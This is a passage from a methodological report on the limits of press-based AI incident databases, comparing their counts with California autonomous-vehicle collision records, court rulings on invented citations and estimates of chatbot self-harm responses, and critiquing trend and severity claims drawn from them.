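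The current rules deliberately allow some overlap. A disinformation campaign and one of its videos may each have an entry if both are useful to someone searching the database. This makes sense for an archive, but adding up entries will sometimes count the same harm twice, even when every editor has followed the rules.

Harm to society as a whole is even harder to classify. One AIID entry concerns evidence that YouTube's recommendations showed more election fraud content to people who already doubted the result of an election. Paeth and colleagues chose to include such cases, though they acknowledged it was unclear whether individual viewers had been harmed. They also found that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement among the people classifying incidents but didn't eliminate it.

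### Checks to make before counting

An analyst should start by merging entries about the same event, both within and across databases. Comparing every pair among AIM's 19,660 entries would take about 193 million comparisons. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, avoids this by first finding a small set of likely matches for each article. A model then predicts whether each pair describes the same incident, and the software groups the articles conservatively. A sample of the results is worth checking by hand for duplicates that a cautious merging rule missed or separate victims that a loose one combined.

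The next step is to separate events from studies, trends, tests, lawsuits and warnings. *Whose Risks Count?* did this on a large scale, screening AIM's entries for actual harm, treating later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident, and merging duplicate records across its three databases. Of the 9,001 incidents that remained, 6,129 came only from AIM. Composite entries can still be evidence of a pattern, but they need their own column, and their victim counts should be left out of the total unless someone has checked what they measure.

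Each remaining case needs the date of the harm. The AIID's rules allow the date of a lawsuit or article only as a fallback, but often no better date is available. *Whose Risks Count?* matched 1,901 incidents to company filings and, because 865 of them had no recorded start date, had to use the date under which the database listed them. An analyst can calculate the yearly totals with and without such cases to see whether the trend depends on them.

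Analysts should save a copy of the data and publish the download date. The AIID offers snapshots, but its live entries change as editors add older cases and merge duplicate company names. AIM's totals change daily, and the relabelling can alter past years. Without a saved copy, another researcher who gets a different total for 2023 can't tell whether the first analyst made a mistake or the database changed.

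## Checking press-based counts against fuller records

Cleaning a database removes duplicates and warnings, but it doesn't reveal the harms missing from it. To find those, an analyst needs a second record of the same kind of harm, compiled without relying on the press. Police files served this purpose in research on demonstrations. Few AI harms have a similar record, but driverless car crashes and court decisions about invented citations come close.

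Ideally, the analyst chooses one kind of harm, one place and one period, writes a definition that fits both records, and looks for each officially recorded case in the press-based database. This gives the share of those cases that the database includes and a list of the missing ones, which may be mostly minor or mostly from obscure companies. Comparing monthly totals is easier but much weaker, because two totals can rise and fall together without having any cases in common.

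### Driverless cars in California

Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report within ten days any collision that causes death, injury or property damage, even if the only damage is a dented bumper. They must also report how many miles the vehicles drive. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lists the collisions individually and had received 915 reports by 9 January 2026.

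Abraham and colleagues used these reports to check the AIID. They found 75 AIID incidents involving autonomous vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025, with 565 reports attached. Of the 128 months, 73 (57%) had no incidents, and no month had more than four. The mean delay between an incident and a report was 170 days, but the model they fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late articles must have pulled the mean up.

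The researchers then compared the two monthly series from January 2019. The AIID had 0 to 4 incidents a month, and California had 0 to 22 collisions. The correlation between them was 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the series move together perfectly and 0 means no linear relationship. To allow for delays in press coverage, the researchers also shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.20, with the AIID two months behind, and it was not statistically significant.

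They also sorted each month of both series into one of six phases borrowed from disease surveillance, such as "rapid expansion". The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance is (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7), or 0.06.

The AIID and official series agreed in only 13 of 85 months, partly because the AIID has so few incidents. The researchers put 46 AIID months in the phase for no known incidents and no official months in that phase, so those 46 months could never agree. All 13 agreements came from the other 39 months, where about eight were expected by chance. The AIID may therefore weakly track collisions, but not well enough for anyone to follow them from month to month.

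Finally, the researchers ran an algorithm that looks for changepoints, the months at which the average level of a series shifts.

| California collision reports | AIID incidents |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | None |
| February 2021 | February 2021 |
| December 2021 | None |
| None | October 2022 |
| August 2023 | None |
| November 2024 | November 2024 |

Only two of the five official changepoints appear in the AIID series. The one in April 2020 probably reflects the pandemic, when companies cut back their testing. The researchers used the same sensitivity setting for both series, but this kind of algorithm gets much less information from a series that never rises above four. Some changepoints may therefore be missing because of small numbers rather than journalists' choices.

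In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, and the company suspended operations. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But in the AIID series, the standardised risk score was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The researchers attribute the increase to a surge in coverage, though it was well within what chance could produce. An analyst using only the AIID would have seen no sign that Cruise had suspended operations.

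### How much the mismatch proves

The comparison is good evidence that monthly AIID counts can't be used to measure collisions in California, but weaker evidence of how much the AIID misses, because the two records differ in scope. The 75 incidents come from several places and include crashes of Teslas under human supervision, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software, and a case in which the navigation app Waze directed drivers towards wildfires. None of these would have produced a California collision report, so the counts could have diverged even if the AIID had included every case within its scope.

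The official record also has gaps. The reporting duty covered companies that were testing vehicles. The California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–2024 session, would have required reports for vehicles in either testing or commercial deployment, which suggests that the existing duty at least partly excluded commercial services.

The mileage figures have the same limit. According to CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025), test mileage fell to about 4.5 million miles in the year to November 2024, although driverless cars were covering far more miles nationally than before. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) puts the following year's total at more than 9 million. These swings may be due more to changes in which permits companies were using than to changes in how much driverless cars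 were driving.

Under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies have had to report collisions in both testing and deployment since 28 April 2026, in line with a federal order. Extending the comparison past that date will mean using a different definition.

Abraham and colleagues also report some inconsistent figures. They describe the overlap as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months. They also write that California had at least one reported collision in every month of that period, but the department's list has none for April 2020, November 2020 or December 2023. These errors are unlikely to hide a strong relationship, but they are a reason to give the exact percentages little weight.

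From December 2020 to November 2024, the AIID had 39 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, and California's list has about 490 collisions. If all 39 incidents were on that list, the AIID would hold about 8% of the list's collisions, which is a rough upper limit. The true share is probably lower because some of the 39 happened elsewhere or weren't collisions, although an entry that covers several crashes would raise it slightly.

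The 39 incidents occurred over 23.4 million test miles in those four years, a rate of 1.67 per million miles. Abraham and colleagues note that this is close to the rate of police-reported crashes for American drivers, about 2.1 per million miles, but warn against comparing the two. The warning is justified, because California's own collision reports give a rate of about 21 per million miles. Much of the difference between 1.67 and 21 must come from minor bumps that neither a newspaper nor the police would record.

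The estimated trend in the AIID's 75 incidents depends on the method. A straight line through the monthly counts is flat, but a regression designed for counts shows a significant rise of 44% roughly every 37 months. Incidents per test mile seem to have fallen from late 2020 to late 2024, but that decline could easily be due to chance.

The study also did not match AIID entries to individual collision reports, so it can't show directly which crashes are missing. They may include rear-end crashes involving a stopped autonomous vehicle, which probably get little press coverage. In *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues analysed 970 California reports and found that 266 of them, or 27%, were crashes of this kind.

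*AVOID* (Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2023) collected 52 crashes from news and social media around the world. In 43.8% of them, someone died or suffered an incapacitating injury. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used federal files on 828 American crashes from 2021 to 2024, of which only 12.4% involved even a definite injury or a deployed airbag. The comparison isn't exact, because the news file is labelled as covering driver-assistance systems and Jang studied automated driving. Even so, a gap this large is what one would expect if newspapers mostly covered the worst crashes.

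Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can still learn a lot by reading the AIID's entries instead of counting them. From the entries alone, they picked out Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016 and Cruise's arrival in 2022 and exit in 2023. They then matched two of these events to important shifts in the official series. This seems a sensible way to use the database, but the researchers already knew the industry's history, so the exercise doesn't show that a panel of experts could do the same for a less familiar technology.

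### Crashes across the United States

Mengesha and colleagues count 537 automated-vehicle crashes that companies reported under the federal order in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The AIID's busiest month for driving incidents had four, so it can't have held more than 48 for all of 2024, even including those abroad.

The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the cars also drove much further. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that they drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.5. The size of that fall depends heavily on the mileage estimates, which, unlike the crash counts, don't come from an official source.

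For 2024, the researchers interpolated between an industry association's cumulative totals for all American autonomous driving, which were 70 million miles by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. After that they had to rely on Waymo, which announced 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, and from these they estimated about 170 million by the end of 2025. They scaled this up to the whole industry using the average of Waymo's 49% share of miles and 68% share of crash reports, which gave a total of about 300 million miles, including 187 million in 2025.

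The 68% figure is a poor substitute for a share of miles. The two would match only if Waymo's cars crashed exactly as often per mile as everyone else's, but the purpose of the calculation is to find the crash rate. The table shows how the result changes with the assumption.

| Assumption | Miles in 2025 | Crashes per million miles | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo drove 49% of all miles | 234 million | 4.4 | −54% |
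| Mengesha and colleagues' estimate | 187 million | 5.5 | −42% |
| Waymo drove 68% of all miles | 137 million | 7.5 | −21% |
| Mileage at which the rate would not have changed | 108 million | 9.4 | 0% |

The last row is very unlikely to be true. If Waymo had driven 49% of the 145 million miles by May 2025, or about 71 million, it must have driven about 99 million more by December. Even if every other company had stopped driving in May, the industry would have driven about 131 million miles in 2025, and the rate would have been 7.8. So if the crash counts are comparable, the rate almost certainly fell, but the drop could be anywhere from a sixth to more than half.

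The 2024 and 2025 crash counts may not be entirely comparable. Several companies can report the same crash, and companies also file updates. Jang removed repeats and crashes outside the study's scope, which reduced 3,773 federal filings to 2,668 distinct crashes on public roads. If the 2024 and 2025 counts contain similar proportions of duplicates, both rates are too high but the percentage fall is still right. The federal order also changed in June 2025, which could have affected only the 2025 count.

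### Court decisions about invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about material that AI systems made up, mostly false citations. The list is a promising second check on press-based counts, because a written decision has a date, a place and a judge's account of what happened.

The list has grown quickly. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quoted an early version with 121 cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 cases in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. On 12 October 2026 the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, according to the legal website Vaquill.

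Three weeks before that, the AIID's newest incident was number 1697. Charlotin's list, which covers only one kind of AI failure, was therefore longer than the entire AIID. If each decision needed its own entry, the AIID would have been missing almost 500 of them even if all its incidents had come from Charlotin's list.

The available figures don't allow a reliable calculation of what share of these decisions the AIID holds. The closest is a count of 19 summer 2026 entries on court filings and similar records, but it includes policy papers and journalism and is based on when editors added the entries, not when judges ruled. Charlotin's list also includes the cases of people who represented themselves in court, which may attract less press interest than lawyers' cases. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society excluded those cases from a sample drawn from the list.

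For a fair comparison, an analyst might take all American decisions from 2025 that involved lawyers and search the AIID for each case name. This would be tedious but feasible, since both collections can be downloaded. The analyst would also have to decide how to treat an AIID entry that covers several decisions.

Charlotin's list is itself only a partial record of invented citations, as its stated scope shows. If the other side spots a false citation and the lawyer quietly withdraws it, there may be no decision to list. The Stanford researcher came across a hearing at which judges had questioned a lawyer about invented citations, but left it out because the court had not yet issued a written opinion.

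The list isn't fully independent of the press either. Reporters use it to find cases, as the Bloomberg Government article shows, so a decision on the list may be more likely to become a news story and then an AIID entry. This complicates using the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both.

### Estimating what every list missed

Capture-recapture is a way to make such an estimate. Suppose a biologist catches 200 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back, then later catches 100 fish and finds that 20 have tags. Tagged fish make up a fifth of the second catch, so they probably make up about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. That would put the total at about 1,000.

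With lists of harms, the first list plays the part of the first catch, and the cases that appear on both lists are the tagged fish:

estimated total = (cases on first list × cases on second list) / cases on both

For the lake, the estimate is 200 × 100 / 20 = 1,000. A common correction for small numbers adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 966.

Capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of cases from the overlap between two lists, assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other, and that every case has some chance of being listed. Two databases compiled from news reports break both assumptions. If AI systems cause 1,000 harms and the press covers 100 of them, the overlap between the databases can be used to estimate only the 100.

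| | First list | Second list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists that could include any of the 1,000 harms | 200 | 100 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Lists that draw only on the 100 covered harms | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| The same, but both lists favour prominent stories | 60 | 50 | 35 | 86 |

In the second row, the calculation correctly gives the number of harms that the press covered, not the total. The other 900 harms have no effect on the result. Adding a third or fourth press-based database wouldn't help, because none of them could include a harm that no outlet had reported.

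The third row assumes that 40 of the 100 stories are prominent. The first database finds 36 of those and 24 of the other 60, and the second finds 30 and 20. Because both databases are more likely to find prominent stories, they overlap more than they would by chance. This makes the lists look more complete than they are, so the estimate falls below even the number of harms in the news.

Matching errors can push the estimate the other way. If, in the first row, an analyst missed five of the 20 shared cases because the two databases described them differently, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,333. In a real comparison, nobody would know whether this error or the dependence between the lists had the larger effect.

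Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method by using three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken, in trials where the true number was known. The 95% intervals, which should contain the true number in 95% of trials, did so when the logs lost records independently and the matching was exact. When the logs lost actions in blocks, the figure fell to 56%. It fell to 19% when two logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that the third could not record. The intervals in that case were barely wider than before, so an analyst looking only at the results would have had no warning that they were wrong.

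Aviation has far better records than AI, yet one recent project chose not to use the method. In *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, Kolomiiets (2026) combined 279,485 accidents and other occurrences from national authorities and global compilations. The compilations might have served as a separate check on the authorities' records, but they were already part of the collection, so the lists weren't independent. Kolomiiets therefore didn't estimate how many occurrences had been missed by every authority.

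AI incident databases have a similar problem. *From Incidents to Insights* describes both the AIID and AIAAIC as drawing mainly on news and trade media, and Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that the AIID and the OECD's monitor share many of their sources. Their search for chatbot self-harm cases in 2025 found six AIID entries and three cases in the OECD's monitor about individual people, but they don't report how many appeared in both. If all three did, the formula would give a total of six, and if only one did, 18.

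The same researchers estimate from usage data that American users had about 4 million conversations that year in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Most of those conversations presumably didn't lead to an injury, so the estimate isn't directly comparable to the counts of six and 18. But comparing the two databases would not have revealed any sign of these conversations.

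## What press-based data can say about frequency and trends

A press-based database can show that a kind of harm happens even if it misses nearly every case. For example, one well-documented case is enough to show that facial recognition can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. It is much harder to tell whether such arrests are becoming more common, and the same entries may not help.

The table lists five claims that people make from incident counts, roughly from the easiest to support to the hardest.

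| Claim | What it needs besides a list of entries |
|---|---|
| This kind of harm has occurred | Good evidence for one case |
| At least 20 cases occurred | Checks that 20 entries are real, distinct and in scope |
| It is rising | The dates of the harms, enough cases to rule out chance, and evidence that the inclusion probability stayed the same (or an estimate of how it changed) |
| It is more common than another harm | A shared unit, and an estimate of how much likelier one harm is than the other to enter the database |
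| It happens at this rate | Estimates of all the harms, recorded or not, and of the exposure, for the same people, place and period |

Counts of press-based entries can easily mislead when used to compare how often different harms occur. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 AIID entries for 2025 that matched their question about American victims of deepfake investment scams, and 12 for chatbots that responded badly to users at risk of self-harm. Yet the bad chatbot responses appear to have been far more common. The FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI that year, while the researchers estimate that chatbots responded badly in about 4 million conversations. Even if only one fraud victim in 20 complains, as older American surveys suggest, the scams would number about 90,000. These figures can't show which problem is worse, because losing one's savings and getting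 a bad reply from a chatbot are very different harms.

### When a count is a safe minimum

Mengesha and colleagues call database counts a "hard lower bound" on harm, because "the true harm cannot fall below what has already been recorded". This is true only if every counted case is real, distinct and in scope. False allegations, duplicate entries about the same death, and safety tests in which nobody was hurt would all inflate the count.

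For common harms, the minimum is probably still correct despite such mistakes, but it may be too low to be useful. The 21 scam entries for 2025 described between 23 and 970,166 victims, based on a language model's reading of them. The lower figure looks like a safe minimum because the FBI received thousands of complaints, but it is only about 0.5% of the number of complaints. The true total could exceed the higher figure, which covers only the scams that reached the database.

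A rising minimum doesn't show that harm is rising. The minimum number of scam victims was 13 for 2024 and 23 for 2025, but both figures would be correct even if the true number had fallen from 100,000 to 50,000.

The framework's software reports a direction from the entries only if it finds at least three matches in each period. This minimum is low, because even if the number of scams and the share recorded by the AIID never changed, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 13 and 21 entries more than a fifth of the time. The self-harm search doesn't meet even this minimum, since it found only two AIID entries for 2024. The researchers still describe the rise in those entries as consistent in direction with their main estimate, which gives the entries more weight than their own rule allows.

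The ACLU's list of wrongful arrests is a better basis for a minimum. It supports the claim that American police have wrongly arrested at least 14 people after false facial recognition results, and readers can check that claim person by person.

### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues, who include the AIID's founder, McGregor, built their framework partly because raw counts are hard to interpret. An analyst begins with a monitoring question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. In the self-harm example, the subjects are conversations between American users and chatbots. The opportunity arises when a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the risk event is a response that encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

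The harm rate can change depending on what the analyst counts as an opportunity for harm. If all chatbot users counted as exposed, the rate could fall simply because millions of people had started using chatbots for recipes. Counting only conversations about self-harm avoids this problem.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

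| Tier | Method |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range |
| 4 | Abstain, because the experts can't agree or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom |

Confidence in the result equals confidence in the weaker of the two estimates. If both trends are clear enough, the harm falls into one of four classes.

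| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The classes describe only the direction of change. A harm can be classed as "mitigating" while total harm is large and growing, if exposure rises faster than the harm rate falls.

The researchers often used the option to abstain, declining to classify wrongful arrests, deepfake investment scams and AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. For the cyberattacks, they used annual reports from the telecoms company Verizon, in which data breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50. But breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and in both years about 70% of them were at firms of unknown size, so the true number at large firms could have risen or fallen. Exposure was even harder to estimate because attackers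 don't disclose failed attacks.

### Where the self-harm estimate comes from

For the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues started with the number of weekly ChatGPT users in the United States, roughly 18% of the total, and scaled it up to cover other chatbots using OpenAI's share of web traffic. They then multiplied by 0.15%, which OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives as the share of users in a given week whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

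In the last step, the researchers used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot responded badly. Their estimates were 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, after OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Inadequate responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% |

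Exposure tripled while the harm rate fell by almost half, so the researchers classified the harm as mitigating, even though total harm rose by two thirds.

The incident databases contributed almost nothing to this result. The framework uses their entries as a lower bound on the harm estimates, but for 2024 the lower bound was two cases and the estimate was 2.4 million. The researchers assumed that the true number was probably between half and twice their estimate, so the databases would have had to record about 1.2 million conversations for 2024 to rule out even the lowest 2.5% of the possibilities.

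The estimate depends much more on the 0.15% share, which OpenAI published in October 2025. The researchers applied it to every month from January 2024 and to every company's chatbot. An error in this figure would not affect the harm rate, because the same percentage is used to calculate both harm and exposure, but it could change the trend in the total. If the share in 2024 had been 0.25%, chatbots would have responded badly in 4 million conversations that year too, and the total would not have risen.

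OpenAI calls the 0.15% an initial estimate that may change materially. It also warns that a system for detecting such rare conversations has to accept some false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 1,000, about two thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

The fall in the harm rate comes entirely from the assumed shares of bad responses. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce such responses, and says the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot. The downward trend could still be right if the tests exaggerated every model's failures equally, but OpenAI's measures show different amounts of improvement in the responses. Some of the figures in the next table come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement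 to its safety report on the model.

| Measure | Models compared | Fall in inadequate responses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real use | Earlier and October versions of GPT-5 | 65% |
| Automated test of over 1,000 hard conversations | Earlier and October versions of GPT-5 | 61% |
| Two tests in the addendum, on self-harm intent and instructions | August and October versions of GPT-5 | 47% and 44% |
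| Clinicians' ratings of 630 responses | GPT-4o and the October version of GPT-5 | 52% |
| Mengesha and colleagues' assumption | GPT-4o and the October version of GPT-5 | 87% |

If the clinicians' figure is right and nothing improved before October, the share of bad responses fell from 60% to 29%, and the total for 2025 was about 6 million, or half of the relevant conversations. The harm would still count as mitigating, but the improvement would be much smaller.

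Annual totals also don't show changes within 2025. The next table applies the researchers' assumptions to single weeks. The researchers give the number of users for the first and last months, and the July figure is interpolated.

| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chatbot users | 34 million | about 165 million | 243 million |
| Users with relevant conversations (0.15%) | 51,000 | about 250,000 | 365,000 |
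| Share with inadequate responses | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Inadequate responses per week | 31,000 | about 150,000 | 29,000 |

On these assumptions, the weekly number rose about fivefold and then dropped back to roughly where it started. It would be accurate to say that the total is rising over the two years, but not in the last months of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

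The December figure also assumes that every chatbot improved as much as ChatGPT. If the others, with nearly 40% of users, had stayed at 60%, there would have been about 100,000 inadequate responses a week in December, more than three times as many as in January 2024. Google, whose Gemini was the second most used chatbot, had published no comparable data by May 2026.

The researchers give their classification a 58.6% weight, with 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. These weights come from a simulation that randomly varies harm and exposure around their estimates, using margins of error that the researchers judged roughly. The simulation varies the two independently, even though an error in the number of users would affect both in the same way. The weights reasonably express doubt, but the 58.6% is not a measured probability.

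### Whether a stable bias cancels out

Mengesha and colleagues expect their classes to be more reliable than the estimates behind them, because a stable bias cancels out. But the bias may not be stable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an insurance proposal that McGregor also co-wrote, suggests that growing underreporting of routine harms "heavily dominates" the extra entries that public attention brings, though it measures neither effect.

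A rise in the inclusion probability from 2% to 3.1% would alone explain the AIID's whole increase from 2024 to 2025, and nobody has measured that probability well enough to rule out such a rise.

There is some evidence that public attention affects how many incidents a database records. Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID's deepfake incidents with worldwide Google searches for "deepfake". After they adjusted for the availability of deepfake tools and for the trend over time, a one-standard-deviation rise in searches was associated with 88% more incidents. The result was not statistically significant, and some of the association may exist because major incidents prompt people to search.

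*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also tests whether advanced general-purpose AI is becoming more reliable. It builds an index of incidents from AIID entries, lawsuits and company disclosures, and an index of use from numbers of users and messages, computing volume and business spending. Incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but use grew much faster, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by over 80%.

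This improvement would disappear if the share of incidents captured by the index had dropped to a fifth of its earlier level over those two years. The underreporting suspected in the proposal suggests that the real improvement was smaller than 80%. The analysts recalculated the ratio with one or two of the data series removed, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. This shows that the result doesn't depend on any single series, but it can't reveal a bias that the remaining series share.

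The size of the fall also depends on which incident data and which measure of AI use the analysts choose. AIID incidents fell by 91% relative to business spending on AI models from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports fell by only 12.5% relative to ChatGPT messages from 2024 to 2025.

The argument that bias cancels is more convincing over a short period, when newsrooms and databases have had little time to change. But short periods have fewer entries, so chance has a larger effect. Analysts also cannot always keep measurements consistent. OpenAI, for example, says that its tools for measuring sensitive conversations will evolve and that later figures may not be directly comparable.

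### Letting experts judge the phase

Abraham and colleagues suggest a less precise approach, in which a panel of experts on the technology would place each AI harm in one of six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, or rare and mitigated. An endemic harm continues at a fairly steady level. Health agencies similarly classified COVID-19 outbreaks by phase because they had to act before they had reliable numbers. Statistical models would inform the panel, but the experts would make the decision.

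The researchers tried this with 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. They measured exposure by GitHub stars for deepfake tools, gradually giving older stars less weight. They used a statistical model to predict the number of incidents each month from this measure, search interest and time, then looked for lasting shifts in the difference between the predicted and actual numbers.

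Researchers found that the AI Incident Database (AIID) averaged 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month before March 2022 and 6.5 a month afterwards. The adjusted level of risk also stayed higher for the remaining 43 months.

The researchers labelled those 43 months "endemic and unmitigated", although their written rules put the months in the "endemic and mitigated" phase. They did so because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. That reason is sensible, and the approach is meant to leave room for judgement, but overriding the rules means readers can't take the label as a finding from the incident data. The choice matters because the two phases call for different policies.

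Other reasonable model settings moved the main shift to dates between September 2021 and January 2023. One version that divided the series more finely labelled February to September 2025 "rare and mitigated", although the AIID averaged 13.2 deepfake incidents a month in that period, more than in any other. It did so because the GitHub measure had risen so much. GitHub stars are a doubtful guide to exposure, since someone who makes a fake video with a commercial app may never visit GitHub.

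Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that no adjustment can fully separate the spread of deepfakes from contributors' growing eagerness to look for them. Their forecasts for the following year ranged from 2.6 to 16.4 incidents a month, depending on the model.

Experts could reasonably call deepfake fraud endemic without knowing its rate, because verified cases keep appearing in many countries. It is harder to say whether the problem is under control. The researchers made the deepfake judgement themselves, without convening a panel. A panel would be more persuasive if it said in advance what evidence would change its mind.

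### Two trend claims, rewritten

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that "documented AI incidents continued to rise", from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. This is accurate as long as readers notice the word "documented". Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* goes further and says that the increase reflects "a broader presence of these systems in real-world settings". Wider use probably did contribute, but the counts can't show how much. The article also points to a similar pattern in the OECD's monitor, though greater press interest in AI would push up both databases. The figures themselves can change too, since Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AIID keeps updating its counts for past years. A more careful version would be:

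When Stanford HAI compiled its 2026 report, the AI Incident Database listed 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024. Wider use of AI, more harm per use and closer press attention could each have contributed to the increase, but the counts do not show by how much.

Time wrote that "reports of AI-related incidents" rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that "incidents" in the first ten months of 2025 had passed the 2024 total. The AIID counts reports and incidents separately, so the change of word could confuse readers. The 50% is close to the 56% growth in incidents that the AI Index found for 2024, so Booth was probably counting incidents throughout. With that reading, and with a caveat that the AIID's lead editor gave in the same article, the claim becomes:

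The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database grew by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the total for the first ten months of 2025 was higher than for all of 2024. The database's lead editor attributes part of the growth to closer media scrutiny of AI.

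## What press-based data can say about severity and causes

Press-based entries can help show how much damage AI incidents did and what went wrong, even when they are useless for calculating a rate. For an engineer preparing to launch a chatbot, this may be more useful than knowing how many incidents other chatbots have had.

### Deaths among the entries

If 10% of a database's chatbot incidents involve a death, the true share of chatbot failures that are fatal is probably much lower, because databases are usually much more likely to record a death than a minor harm. In the earlier invented example, a true share of 1% appeared as 69% in the database. The 10% figure also can't be used to estimate users' risk of death, because the entries don't show how many people use chatbots or how many deaths went unrecorded.

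Knowing the direction of the bias helps, though. If a database is at least as likely to record a fatal harm as a non-fatal one, then, apart from chance, deaths can't make up a larger share of all harms than they do of the entries. The 10% would then be a maximum. The assumption is probably safe for driverless cars, because a fatal crash is hard to hide. It is less safe for chatbots, because nobody may ever connect a death with the conversations that came before it, while a chatbot's rude reply to a journalist can be in the news the same day.

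One reliable entry can show that an outcome is possible, much as doctors use a report on a single patient to flag a possible side effect. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The case, which appears in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, does not show how often such detectors fail, but it gives schools that considered false alarms a minor nuisance good reason to reconsider.

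Incidents more severe than the worst one in a database can still happen. If the severity of new entries follows the same pattern as that of old ones, there is an even chance that the worst entry will be a new one by the time the database has doubled in size. The AIID grew by about three quarters between March 2025 and September 2026, so its current worst entry may not remain the worst for long. AI systems also gain new abilities and uses, which makes the old pattern a poor guide. For example, a self-driving test car first killed a pedestrian in March 2018, so no list compiled by the end of 2017 could have included such a death.

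### Scoring severity from articles

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* scores each AIID incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in ten categories of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy. The categories come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* left severity for a later version, so the tracker's developers wrote their own criteria.

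Mylius explains that a language model scores the incidents in two steps. It first summarises the reports and lists the harms, then rates the harms from that list alone, because commentary in the articles had led it to misjudge some incidents. Mylius doesn't treat scores in different categories as equivalent, so a 3 for financial loss and a 3 for physical harm need not be equally bad. Spot-checks suggested that for about 20% of incidents, the model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's, which is a large difference on a five-point scale.

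People don't agree closely with each other either. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and scored each incident in all ten categories. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This figure may understate how often they agreed. Most incidents presumably cause negligible harm in most categories, and when nearly all the scores are the same, a measure of this kind can be low even if the reviewers usually agree.

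The reviewers then agreed on final scores, and the researchers compared eight language models' scores with them. Several models matched or beat the 0.31. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now tells users that its software agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, which is a low standard for severity. The comparison may also make the models look better than they are, since a score that two people have discussed is likely to be less erratic than one person's first attempt.

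Agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because the reviewers, like the models, had to base their scores on the articles alone. If no article mentioned that a victim later lost a job, the reviewers and models would all miss it and still agree.

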